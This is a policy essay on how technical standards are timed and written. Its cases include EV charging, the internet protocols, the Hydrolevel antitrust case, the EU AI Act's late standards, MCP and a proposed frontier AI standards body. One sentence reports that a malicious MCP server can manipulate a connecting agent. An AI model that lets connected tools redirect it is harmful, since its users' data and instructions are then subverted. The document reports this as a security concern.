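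Li also calculated the number of stations that would be best for buyers and carmakers taken together. It was 17.7 per cent lower than the number the companies built under separate standards, and also lower than the number they built under a common standard. On these figures, duplication was a bigger problem than the companies' reluctance to serve a rival's customers.

The estimate of investment has a weakness, though. Li capped each company at the number of stations it actually built, so the simulation could show companies building less under a common standard, but never more. Nissan may well have cut back as Li predicts, but BMW and Tesla, which reached the cap with or without a common standard, might have expanded.

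The estimate of what drivers gain looks more reliable, because Li could check part of it against a real price. Li estimated that access to Nissan's type of charger was worth about $426 to the average Tesla buyer, and Tesla sold an adapter for $450. But the $500 million leaves out the cost of converting existing stations, and Li held car prices fixed. The numbers may also have changed, since the study is unpublished and Li's website lists it as under revision for the American Economic Review, with a newer version dated August 2023.

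Li's results are more encouraging than Gross's because they show the market growing, not just business moving between firms. But they come from a simulation, whereas Gross measured a change that actually happened. Both find that compatibility shifts business from some firms to others, and a drafter can usually work out in advance which firms will lose.

### Connecting AI to other software

The scholars who think hydrogen needs standards to grow don't think AI does, because AI doesn't require a chain of separate businesses to start up at the same time and they see few other obstacles to its growth. They think AI needs standards mainly to limit harm. Events have largely supported their view. Chatbots gained millions of users and earned their developers large revenues without a shared technical standard, since someone who asks ChatGPT a question doesn't need it to work with Claude.

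Compatibility matters more for AI *agents*, models that carry out tasks by using other software. An agent that handles complaints may have to look up a customer's account in one system and issue a refund in another. Without a common interface, developers must write a separate connector for each combination of AI product and tool. Five products and 200 tools could need 1,000 connectors. If they all followed one specification, each product and tool would need to implement it once, for a total of 205 implementations.

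The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, is a specification of this kind. The owner of a tool sets up a program called a server, which describes the tool's functions to an agent and lets the agent use them. According to *Protocols in Production*, a newsletter article from AI Central, a single server works with every major AI product, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have adopted the protocol.

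MCP, like CUDA, started as one company's design. It moved closer to being an agreed standard when Anthropic donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body launched in December 2025 as part of the non-profit Linux Foundation. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) reported that it had 305 member organizations by 22 October 2026.

Developers have adopted the protocol quickly. By February 2026 they were downloading its software kits 97 million times a month and had published more than 10,000 servers, according to AI Central. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users' requests to tools through MCP in August were 98 times their January level.

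These numbers show that people use MCP, but not how much the industry has grown because of it. Automated systems can download the same software repeatedly. The foundation, which promotes the protocol, gives only the multiple, and a 98-fold increase may be less impressive than it sounds if the January figure was low. Demand for agents was also rising for other reasons. Gross could compare railways with steamships that the change of gauge did not directly affect, but there is no obvious comparison group for MCP. Without MCP, companies would probably still have connected agents to their software, but more slowly and at greater expense.

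Some of the growth also came before the protocol suited heavy use. Jaiswal (2026) explains in *MCP 2026-07-28* that the protocol's designers first had in mind a single AI application talking to a program on the same computer. The July 2026 version lets any available server handle any request, so a company can add servers as traffic grows. The foundation says the surge was already under way by then.

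A second protocol, Agent2Agent, lets agents pass tasks to each other. Google introduced it in April 2025, IBM merged a competing design into it by August, and more than 150 organizations now support it. AI companies seem to have settled these questions faster than carmakers did, perhaps because none had spent years building a private network it wanted to protect.

### Whether safety assurance brings in customers

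The promises that AI developers made at Seoul and the White House concern safety rather than compatibility. A model can be connected to a database without a safety framework. A safety commitment could still help the industry grow if customers were holding back out of fear, as they might with electrical wiring hidden inside a wall.

Some evidence suggests that businesses do hold back, mostly over security. AI Central's *MCP Moves From Protocol to Production* describes security as the biggest barrier to large organizations adopting the protocol. It cites Randy Bias of the software company Mirantis, who said that security teams could not let unapproved agents on developers' laptops reach health records or customers' personal details. The security firm Invariant Labs had also reported that a malicious server could manipulate an agent that connected to it.

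Software companies have responded with controls. Microsoft released a way to run MCP servers that requires users to log in and can limit an agent to what its user has permission to see. Salesforce lets a customer's administrators decide which servers the customer's agents may use.

These controls probably win over some hesitant buyers, but there is little evidence of how many. Most accounts come from companies with something to sell, and they do not compare adoption before and after the controls appeared. A better study would follow similar businesses that got the controls at different times and count how many in each group began using agents. Until someone does this, the claim that safety assurance increases AI adoption is plausible but largely untested.

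Even strong evidence would support only some kinds of safety standard. A hospital considering an AI agent has good reason to worry about leaks of its patients' records, and may refuse to buy until somebody has checked the agent's security. It has much less reason to ask whether the same model could help a stranger make a biological weapon, because that harm is external and choosing a different supplier would do little to protect the hospital from it. Customers may therefore pay for good security but care little about the thresholds that make up most of a safety framework. The people who write those thresholds will usually have to justify them by the harm they prevent, and should not count on sales to make companies follow them.

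Companies do have one commercial reason to care about such harm, since a disaster could lead governments to restrict the whole industry. Italy has already blocked ChatGPT temporarily, though over data protection, which a safety framework would not have settled. But tighter restrictions after a serious accident would hurt careful and careless developers alike, so each is tempted to free-ride on the others' care.

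## Decide when to set a standard

Until someone writes down what careful developers should do, careless ones can free-ride more easily, which is a reason to write a safety standard soon. But a standard written before engineers understand the technology may commit everyone to a poor design. Fire chiefs voted for a national hose thread in 1875 and later changed their recommendation twice, so a city that promptly adopted the 1875 thread would have ended up with the wrong one.

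Waiting too long can also cause problems. By the time the fire-protection bodies settled on a standard thread in 1905, cities already owned hydrants and hoses that did not fit it. California's hydrogen code came out after the first stations were due to open. If a safety standard is late, people may get hurt in the meantime, and revising the standard later cannot undo their injuries.

There is little research on when to set a standard. *Impact of Industry Conditions on Innovation* notes that many writers warn against standardizing too early or too late, but that nobody had systematically studied how timing affects innovation. Drafters have to rely on economic theory, a few disputed histories and some comparisons between firms or countries.

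### Why users may stay with an old technology

In *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985), the economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner asked whether firms could get stuck with an old technology when they would all prefer a new one. They showed that this can't happen if every firm knows that the others want the new technology. The last firm to decide will switch once the rest have, so the firm before it can switch safely, and the same reasoning applies back to the first firm.

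Firms can get stuck on an old technology when they don't know what the others want. Suppose two firms share an old technology. If both switched to a new one, each firm's result would be equally likely to fall anywhere from a loss of 10 to a gain of 10. Each firm knows only its own figure. If they end up on different technologies, each loses 6 because their products no longer work together. Either firm can switch now or wait to see what the other does.

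Once one firm has moved, the other will follow unless following would cost it more than 6. There is a one-in-five chance that it won't follow, so moving first carries an expected cost of 1.2. A firm that waits avoids this cost and can still follow if the other moves first. A firm should move first only if it would gain more than 2. If it would gain 2, moving first is worth 0.8 on average (2 minus 1.2). Waiting is also worth 0.8, because there is a 40 per cent chance that the other firm will move first and bring the same gain.

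So if both firms would gain 1, neither moves and both are worse off. Farrell and Saloner called this *excess inertia*. The firms could avoid it by talking, for instance in a standards committee. But talking also lets a reluctant firm say that it is reluctant. In this example, a firm that knew its rival would lose from the change would need a gain of 2.4 before moving first, so it might hold back even when it would gain more than its rival would lose.

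*Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) considers a case where users have to move to a new technology gradually. Early adopters bear more than their share of the burden of incompatibility, which discourages them from switching. A seller of the old technology can discourage them further by cutting its price, and even a temporary cut may keep the new technology out permanently.

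An industry can also switch too readily, because people who stay with the old technology may be stranded as others leave. Farrell and Saloner called this *excess momentum*. In the two-firm example, a firm that would gain 3 switches first. Its rival follows and loses 5, because it would lose 6 by staying behind. Together, the two firms are worse off by 2.

Converters make a bad choice of standard do less harm. In *Four Paths to Compatibility*, Farrell and Simcoe (2011) treat them as an alternative to agreeing on a standard. Examples include Tesla's charging adapter and the reducer that lets a fire crew connect hoses of different sizes, though the reducer only helps if the crew has one on the engine.

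The risk of lock-in is a much weaker reason to delay a safety standard than a compatibility standard. A city that changed its fire-hose thread alone might lose its neighbours' help. An AI developer that adopts a stricter test for dangerous capabilities alone may spend more or release its model later, but the model still works with everyone else's software. Lock-in does matter somewhat for tests, because changing a test makes it harder to compare new models with old ones.

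### The QWERTY keyboard

The QWERTY keyboard is the best-known example of lock-in, but probably a bad one. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David argued that the layout had outlived its purpose. Christopher Latham Sholes and his partners arranged the letters around 1870, largely to stop the type bars of an early typewriter from jamming. Later machines did not need this layout, but typists had already learned it, so offices bought QWERTY machines and new typists learned QWERTY too. August Dvorak patented a different layout in 1936, but hardly anyone switched to it. According to David, experiments by the US Navy showed that the extra speed would repay the cost of retraining a typist within ten days of full-time work.

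Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that there was little evidence QWERTY was much worse. The Navy had measured the progress of its two groups of typists in different ways, and Dvorak, then a naval officer, may have been involved in the study. In 1956 Earle Strong ran another test for the federal government. Ten typists who switched to Dvorak's keyboard needed more than 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. When Strong then gave them and a group of QWERTY typists further training, the QWERTY group improved more. Later studies found that Dvorak's layout had an advantage of a few per cent at most.

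Liebowitz and Margolis make the stronger argument about keyboards. If a new layout is only slightly faster, a typist may be sensible to keep the old one. Anyone who claims that an early standard has trapped an industry should therefore compare what users would gain by switching with the money and effort it would take.

Margolis has also questioned the broader assumption that markets cannot solve the problems of new technologies in the ways they solve those of older technologies. Regulators can misjudge which products will take over. Spulber (2008), in *Unlocking Technology*, points out that the European Commission wrongly predicted that Microsoft's Media Player would dominate other players.

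The fire hydrants are better evidence that lock-in can do harm, because many cities put off converting even though most couplings were cheap to modify and the benefit in a large fire was obvious.

### German firms in certain and uncertain markets

Whether a standard helps or hinders new products may depend on how settled the market is. *The impact of standards and regulation on innovation in uncertain markets* (Blind, Petersen and Riillo, 2017) compares the effects of formal standards and regulation on firms' *innovation efficiency* at different levels of market uncertainty. Innovation efficiency is roughly how much innovation a firm gets for the effort it puts in, and market uncertainty is broadly how hard it is for firms to tell how their market will develop. The data come from the German part of the Community Innovation Survey, which asks firms about their new products and processes and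 their spending on innovation.

| | Low market uncertainty | High market uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Formal standards | Lower innovation efficiency | Higher innovation efficiency |
| Regulation | Higher innovation efficiency | Lower innovation efficiency |

Blind and his co-authors had expected a difference for two reasons. Regulators may know less than firms do, which matters more when a market is changing fast. Established firms may also capture the rules and use them against competitors, which is easier in a settled market, where they already know which rules would suit them.

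The survey results are not enough to conclude that a young industry should write standards early and that regulators should hold off until it settles down. The survey compares firms that face different conditions, but it doesn't follow one industry from before a standard to after it. Innovative firms may also be more likely to use standards or help write them, in which case the innovation would partly explain the standards. The survey also leaves out companies that a standard kept out of the market altogether. Finally, innovation efficiency doesn't include harm, so a regulation that made firms less efficient might still have been worth having if it prevented enough injuries.

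Menon Economics' *Macroeconomic effects of European standardisation* also uses Community Innovation Survey data. It reports that firms in sectors with more European standards have more innovations that are new to the market and fewer that are new only to the firm. But this is a correlation, and it may arise because inventive sectors need more standards.

### Mobile phones in Europe and America

In the 1980s most American mobile phones used one analogue standard, while European countries had several incompatible ones. After the move to digital phones, Europe had the common standard and the United States had several incompatible ones.

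European telephone authorities began work on a common digital mobile phone system in 1982. In 1987 operators from thirteen countries agreed to build networks to this standard, called GSM, and the European Community reserved radio frequencies for it. The first commercial network opened in Finland in 1991. The American regulator let each operator choose its own technology, and by the late 1990s the United States had at least three incompatible digital systems.

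Europeans took up mobile phones faster than Americans. By 2001 the European Union had more than 70 subscriptions per hundred people, and the United States had about 45. Some of that gap had nothing to do with standards, since Americans usually paid to receive mobile calls and had cheap local calls on landlines. *The evolution of markets under entry and standards regulation* (Harald Gruber and Frank Verboven, 2001) compared countries around the world and found that mobile phones spread faster in those with a single standard, though the effect was clearer for analogue phones than for digital ones.

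America's approach did better at producing the next technology. GSM phones share a frequency by taking turns. The American company Qualcomm developed a system in which many phones transmit on the same frequencies at once, and a code separates one call from another. It entered commercial service in 1995, after European operators had committed to GSM. In 1998 the European Telecommunications Standards Institute chose a form of the same technique, code division, for third-generation phones.

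If every country had required GSM in 1991, Qualcomm might never have found a large market in which to prove its technology. Competition in the United States helped, and so did South Korea's government, which gambled by making that technology the single national standard when few people had tested it commercially.

Foucart and Li write in *Role of Technology Standards in Product Innovation* that standards help a technology spread but can also keep it in use for too long. Europe largely avoided this problem because it could adopt the results of other countries' experiments, but a worldwide standard leaves nobody to experiment.

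*Standards Battles and Public Policy* (2007), a theoretical study by Luís Cabral and Tobias Kretschmer, gives similar advice for a policymaker who does not know which of two competing standards is better. An impatient policymaker should back the leader early, while a patient one should wait and then support whichever is behind. That support keeps both standards in use for longer and gives users more time to find out which they prefer.

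### Revising on a schedule

Timing matters less if the drafters can correct their mistakes. The American Petroleum Institute (API), some of whose standards state regulators copied for shale gas, follows rules set by the American National Standards Institute, which accredits it. Those rules provide for three review cycles:

- *Periodic maintenance* is the usual one. A committee must revise, reaffirm or withdraw the standard at least every five years, though API allows a single extension of up to two years.
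- *Continuous maintenance* lets anyone propose a change at any time. The committee has to respond according to a published timetable.
- *Stabilized maintenance* is for mature technology. The committee leaves the standard alone and reviews it every ten years, but it cannot put a safety or health standard on this cycle.

A schedule gives firms some of the certainty that Wilmerding asked for in 1896, when he complained that inspectors kept changing their requirements. The *National Electrical Code*, which grew out of his meeting, now has a new edition every three years, so manufacturers know roughly when the rules will change and can run down their stock.

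Even with a review schedule, a busy committee can reaffirm a standard without thinking hard about it. Revising a standard also does little about equipment already in place. A new edition of a wiring code, for example, usually applies to new work and doesn't require owners to rewire existing houses. AI developers are in a better position because they can change a model within days if it runs on their own computers. But if they publish the model's weights, they can't change the copies other people have made.

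### Europe's late standards for AI

The European Union's AI Act shows what can happen when a law depends on standards that don't exist yet. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as those used to choose staff or judge borrowers. The law states the requirements in general terms, and *harmonized standards*, which European standard-setting organizations write at the Commission's request, fill in the details. If a company follows one of these standards, the authorities presume that it has met the matching legal requirement, which is called a *presumption of conformity*.

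The Commission asked in May 2023 for these standards to be ready by April 2025. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standard-setting organizations missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first harmonized standard, EN 18286, appeared in October 2026 and covers quality management. The law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that it gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the Act. The other standards were still in development that month.

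The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models, the category that includes frontier AI. It points developers to a code of practice instead, but according to the European Parliament briefing, following the code does not give them a presumption of conformity.

Meanwhile, the start of the high-risk rules was getting closer. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a postponement. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, explained that she wanted standards and guidelines to be ready first and was not abandoning the rules, as TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* reports. The change became law in July 2026:

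| High-risk systems | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Late standards were only part of the reason the original dates changed. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) says that they made compliance more burdensome than expected, but it also cites delays in setting up national authorities and procedures for assessing products. Technology companies had also been lobbying for looser rules, so the dates might have changed even if the standards had arrived on time.

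Lawmakers also had to decide whether the new dates should depend on the standards. According to Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, the Commission had proposed that a transition period begin once standards or similar specifications were available, and that the rules for stand-alone systems apply by 2 December 2027 at the latest. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Reset* reports that lawmakers agreed on fixed dates instead.

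Setting a fixed date for a duty to begin seems better than waiting until a standard is ready, because waiting gives companies that dislike the duty a reason to slow the standards committee down. If the date is fixed, they will have to comply with or without a standard, so they have a reason to hurry the committee. The risk is that the committee is late again and small companies have to work out the requirements themselves.

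They can start now, in any case. In Digi.no's *Forsinkelsen av KI-forordningen er en gave. Ikke kast den bort*, a Norwegian member of the drafting committee argues that the delay does not change the requirements, and that the standards will make compliance clearer but not easier.

To work faster, drafters would have to give something up, such as public accountability. Mueller and Yoo observe that making rule-writers accountable to the public often slows them down. In November 2026, with most of the standards still unfinished, the European Ombudswoman asked the Commission to ensure that the organizations write them more openly (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)). Conflict within committees can also cause delay.

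### What can change in three years of drafting

Europe's first AI standard appeared 41 months after the Commission's request, so three years is a reasonable guess for how long it takes to draft one. AI models can change a lot in that time.

METR, a research organization that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it. When METR published this measure in March 2025, the length had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. More recent estimates put the doubling time closer to four months.

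If task length doubles every four months, it doubles nine times in three years, which multiplies it by 2⁹, or 512. At seven months per doubling, it doubles about 5.1 times, which multiplies it by about 35. Suppose the best models can do one-hour tasks when a committee first meets. By the time the committee publishes three years later, the best models could do 35-hour tasks (nearly a week's work) at the slower rate, or 512-hour tasks (about 13 weeks' work) at the faster rate.

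The trend may not last for three years, and most people would not trust a model that fails half the time to work alone. METR's tasks are mostly software problems with clear answers, so progress may be slower in messier work. A model that can do tasks 512 times as long is also not 512 times as dangerous, because some long tasks, such as tidying up a company's accounts, are harmless, and a short answer to the wrong person could help cause a disaster.

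The measure itself has aged quickly. In May 2026, METR warned that its current tasks could not give reliable results above 16 hours. A standard that required this test in March 2025 would have needed a replacement test 14 months later, less than halfway through a three-year committee process.

Rules that name a particular test or number tend to become outdated fastest. Mueller and Yoo say this of detailed specifications in general, though they acknowledge that such specifications give firms clearer guidance. The AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. As developers learn to train models more efficiently, models below that threshold become more capable. The Commission can change the threshold, but someone has to notice that it is outdated.

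Rules about who must do what usually last longer. Whatever its models can do, a company can name the person responsible for testing, report accidents within a fixed time and show its results to an outsider. EN 18286 is mostly this kind of standard. A rule can also keep pace with the technology if it is triggered by technical progress rather than by a date. Anthropic's 2023 promise to retest a model after each roughly fourfold increase in effective computing power would lead to more frequent tests if training sped up.

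Long-lasting rules can be easy to satisfy on paper. A rule to "test for dangerous capabilities by suitable methods" might never need revising, but a company could comply by running a few bad tests. It would be better to put the lasting duties in the main standard and the current tests and thresholds in an annex kept under something like continuous maintenance. If a small group revised the annex every six months, the length of tasks that models could do would grow between versions by a factor of about 2.8 at the faster rate and about 1.8 at the slower one. Drafters could allow for this growth by leaving a margin in the thresholds, as the wiring tables did.

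## Choose who writes the standard

A small group that revises a list of tests every six months decides which dangers companies must look for and, in effect, which models pass. A company with an employee in the group may be tempted to favour tests that suit its own products.

| Author | Example | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dominant firm | Nvidia, with CUDA | It can decide quickly | It can change the rules to suit its own products |
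| Open engineering forum | Internet Engineering Task Force | Anyone who spots a mistake can point it out | Arguments drag on once money is at stake |
| Industry body | Frontier Model Forum | Members know the technology and can share costs | Members can write rules that keep others out |
| Public agency | A federal regulator | It answers to the public and can compel firms | It may pick a poor technology and hold everyone to it |

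Many real bodies are mixtures. For example, state regulators copied an industry body's shale gas standards into law.

### How the internet's engineers beat a formal committee

In the 1970s and 1980s, several of these authors tried to set the rules for connecting computers. IBM, then the dominant computer maker, announced its own network design in 1974. It worked well for customers who bought everything from IBM, but rival manufacturers had to follow a design that IBM could change at any time.

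In 1977, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) began work on an alternative called Open Systems Interconnection. ISO's members are national standards bodies, and many of the people who wrote the standards came from computer makers and telephone authorities. Telephone authorities generally wanted a network to set up a connection before sending data, as in a phone call, while many computer engineers wanted to send each packet of data separately and have the computers at either end deal with any that got lost. The committees settled the disagreement by including both methods, along with five versions of the protocol that managed delivery. Two products could therefore follow ISO's standards and still be unable to communicate.

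The engineers behind TCP/IP had a simpler design and, more importantly, software that already worked. From 1986 they met as the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). It has no formal members, and anyone can join its mailing lists. Working groups look for "rough consensus", which the chair judges by whether the group has dealt with the serious objections, not by counting votes. For much of the IETF's history, a specification could advance beyond the first stage only after there were at least two independent implementations that worked together. That rule exposed ambiguities that a committee might have missed on paper.

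Governments helped both sides. The American military made TCP/IP compulsory on its research network from 1 January 1983 and paid for a version that universities could use cheaply. From August 1990, federal agencies had to buy networking products that followed ISO's standards. Many bought them but kept using TCP/IP, and the government dropped the requirement in 1995.

The open forum did better in this contest, but its openness was only part of the reason. TCP/IP also had military funding, a head start and software that cost almost nothing. In 1992 the IETF's leaders misjudged their members when a senior board proposed replacing part of the internet's addressing system with an ISO protocol. The engineers objected so strongly that the IETF changed how it chose its leaders and who approved standards.

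### What happened when the internet became valuable

The IETF slowed down as companies began to make money from the internet. The economist Timothy Simcoe studied why in *Standard Setting Committees* (2012). He measured how long the IETF's working groups took to bring each proposal from first draft to agreement. From 1993 to 2003, the typical time for a standard more than doubled.

Harder technical problems or overworked volunteers might have caused the same delay. To separate these explanations, Simcoe compared standards with IETF documents that give information or report experiments but don't tell anyone what to build. The same groups produce both kinds, but companies have less reason to fight over a document that nobody has to follow. He also used email addresses to estimate the share of each group's participants who came from companies rather than universities and other non-commercial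 organizations. In groups with a larger commercial share, standards took longer relative to the informational documents, whereas overwork should have delayed both.

The comparison is persuasive, but it is weaker evidence than an experiment because companies may have sent more people to the groups whose standards were hardest to write. Simcoe also measured time rather than quality, and some of the extra argument may have improved the standards.

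Higher stakes can delay a standard. Suppose two companies want different designs, and each loses $1 million for every month without a standard. If having its own design chosen is worth an extra $3 million, a company won't hold out for more than three months, even if it is sure to win. Now suppose the market grows, so that winning is worth an extra $24 million and each month of delay costs $2 million. The company might then hold out for a year.

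People who lose patience with a standards body can sometimes start another. Mueller and Yoo write that Tim Berners-Lee, the Web's inventor, and several early browser developers grew tired of the IETF's "endless philosophical rat holes" and formed the World Wide Web Consortium in the mid-1990s. Mueller and Yoo think this kind of competition can keep standards bodies responsive.

Competition between forums is riskier for safety standards. Browser makers who left the IETF still needed web pages to work for everybody, so they had a reason to agree on a useful standard. An AI developer that dislikes a strict test for dangerous capabilities could move to a forum with an easier test, and its model would work just as well. A safety body needs some other way to settle disputes, such as a deadline after which members with no stake in the outcome decide.

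### How a company turned the boiler code against a rival

Companies can also misuse a good standard by controlling how others interpret it. The US Supreme Court considered such a case in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982).

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a professional society, writes a safety code for boilers that 46 states had adopted by the time of the case. Because a boiler without enough water can explode, one paragraph of the code required many heating boilers to have a device that shut off the fuel when the water fell to the lowest visible part of the gauge glass. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. In the mid-1960s a small company called Hydrolevel began selling one with a short time delay, and in early 1971 it won over an important McDonnell & Miller customer, Brooklyn Union Gas.

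What followed took only a few weeks:

1. John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee responsible for that part of the code. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, who worked for a boiler insurer, and planned a question to put to ASME.
2. McDonnell & Miller wrote to ASME to ask whether a fuel cutoff could include a time delay.
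3. ASME's staff passed the letter to Hardin. He was allowed to answer it as an unofficial inquiry, without consulting the whole subcommittee, so he drafted the reply to a question he had helped to plan.
4. The reply went out on ASME's letterhead. It warned that a device with a time delay gave no positive assurance that the water would stay above a dangerous level.
5. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff used the letter to persuade customers that Hydrolevel's device broke the code.

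The warning was misleading. The code specified how low the water could be when the fuel shut off, so a device with a delay could comply if an installer placed it high enough. Hydrolevel found out about the letter in 1972 and asked for a correction. ASME then confirmed that the code did not forbid time delays, but James, who by then chaired the subcommittee, had helped word the reply. Hydrolevel still had trouble selling its product.

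Hydrolevel sued in 1975. McDonnell & Miller settled for $750,000 and the insurer for $75,000, but ASME went to trial and lost. The jury set damages at $3.3 million, which antitrust law triples. ASME argued that it had neither approved the scheme nor gained from it. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that ASME was liable anyway, because its volunteers had acted with *apparent authority*, meaning that outsiders reasonably took them to be speaking for ASME. The majority reasoned that ASME could best prevent such abuses and that liability would encourage it to do so. Justice Lewis Powell, dissenting, objected to imposing such heavy liability on a non-profit for acts that did not benefit it.

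The ruling gives standard-setting organizations a strong reason to control who answers questions about their rules. An AI standard would raise many such questions, such as whether an old model counts as a new one that needs testing after its developer retrains part of it. An employee of a rival should not decide that. The scheme against Hydrolevel would have been much harder to carry out if several people without a commercial interest had been required to approve each answer and every answer had been published.

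### The case for private AI standards, and who can afford them

Mueller and Yoo think private standards are the best available way to govern AI, even though they know these standards are open to capture. They call this a "second-best" argument. An ideal system would be expert, quick, cheap to enforce and accountable to the public, but these qualities conflict. Mueller and Yoo therefore compare private standards with regulation as governments actually practise it.

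One of their examples is the Clipper Chip, a US government encryption standard from the 1990s that would have let law enforcement read encrypted messages. A researcher found serious security flaws in it, few people adopted it, and the government abandoned it within a few years. By contrast, users can reject a bad private standard and choose another. Many people once expected Bluetooth to become the main way of connecting devices to local wireless networks, but users chose Wi-Fi because it had better range and speed.

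These examples support letting private groups write compatibility standards more than they support letting them write safety standards. A person with a slow wireless connection can buy a different product, but a dangerous AI model may harm people who aren't its customers.

The main objection is that leading companies will write rules that only they can afford. Suppose a standard requires $20 million of testing for each new model. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1 per cent of its revenue on testing one model, while a company with $100 million would spend 20 per cent. The large company might support the rule for honest reasons and still gain from it.

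Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, warns of a "safety cartel" in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, finds it suspicious that American companies called for a slower pace just as Chinese models were undercutting them on price. Von Thun and Loke also believe that many of the safety concerns are genuine. That makes the problem harder, because finding out whether the companies are sincere would not settle it.

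Mueller and Yoo reply that good design and government support can keep capture under control. They want a process open to participants such as academics and civil society groups, as well as companies. This is a reasonable answer, but an open process only helps those who have the time to take part. A small company or charity may be unable to pay an engineer to attend meetings for three years. Somebody would have to fund its participation, and voting rules would have to stop the large companies from outvoting everyone else. The 1896 wiring conference dealt with the voting problem by letting manufacturers speak but not vote.

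Exempting small companies would reduce the cost problem. Anthropic's proposals for federal law would cover a developer of very large models only if it earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research, as Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains. That would exempt most start-ups, but a company just above the revenue threshold would still spend about 4 per cent of its revenue on the $20 million of tests, forty times the share that the largest company in the example would pay.

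A rule can also exclude competitors even when complying with it costs little. Suppose a standard required developers to cut off any user who misused a model. A company that runs its model on its own computers could comply, but a company that publishes its model's weights could not. The rule may have a good safety reason, but it would also protect the first company from a cheaper rival. The drafters should have to explain, ideally to people who work for neither company, what harm the rule prevents and whether another safeguard would also prevent it.

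### The body that three developers are planning

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a new organization to test the most powerful AI models before release. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory organization for American securities brokers. On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on the idea.

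Nine days later the news site The Information, citing unnamed sources, reported that the three companies had tentatively named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, later reports added that the body would write standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors.

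The plan resembles FINRA less closely than the comparison suggests:

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal, July 2026 | The three companies' plan, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Brokers that deal with the public, because federal law requires it | Frontier developers, by choice at first; later, anyone releasing a frontier model in the United States | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning it; no membership rules announced |
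| Who pays | Mainly its members | Mostly the industry | Not announced |
| Who governs | A board with more public than industry members | A board with a majority of independent experts | Not announced |
| Government's role | The Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it and approves most of its rules | Backing from Washington | None, according to the reports |

The lack of a government role matters most. The companies originally wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. Without federal oversight, the new body could write standards, but a developer could apparently ignore them by not joining. Nobody has said what the body could do to a member that broke its rules.

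Other leading companies have mixed views. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Elon Musk of xAI welcomed Hassabis's proposal. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in June for a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models, but his company is now helping to plan a weaker body. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised Trump against an industry body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

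A federal agency would have the legal power that the new body lacks, but whoever controlled the White House might be able to control the agency. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standard-setting and auditing for that reason. His argument is stronger against an agency that takes orders from the president than against one that the law protects from the president's control. It also works only if the private body is independent of the companies that pay for it.

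By early December the three companies had apparently not announced a launch, a chief executive or a charter. If the body opens in early 2027, its standards for certifying auditors will come too late to guide signatories of the White House Accord, who are due to hire auditors by 31 December. It could still help by defining what makes an auditor independent, which the Accord does not do.

### What competitors may agree on

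A body where competitors write rules together must comply with antitrust law, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, almost automatically, but they usually judge standards by their overall effect on competition. This leaves room for companies to cooperate on safety.

The clearest guidance comes from 2014, when the two federal antitrust agencies, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks, such as signs of an attack and ways to defend against it. The agencies distinguished this from information about prices, customers, output or business plans. A legal analysis on Mondaq suggests that similar reasoning would apply to AI companies that warn each other about weaknesses in their models, attempts to misuse them, or accidents.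 Joint testing can also be lawful.

Agreeing on when to release models is much riskier. Any company may delay its own model for safety reasons. But if competitors agree that none of them will release a more capable model before June, customers have fewer products to choose from, and each company faces less pressure to compete because its rivals are waiting too. That makes the agreement look like a cartel's limit on output, even if the companies sincerely fear what the models could do.

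A safety motive may not be a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineering society's rule that forbade members to compete on price when bidding for work. The society argued that low bids would lead to careless engineering and endanger the public. The Court rejected this argument because antitrust law does not let competitors justify an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful. An expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cites the case as a reason not to let agencies trade off competition against safety.

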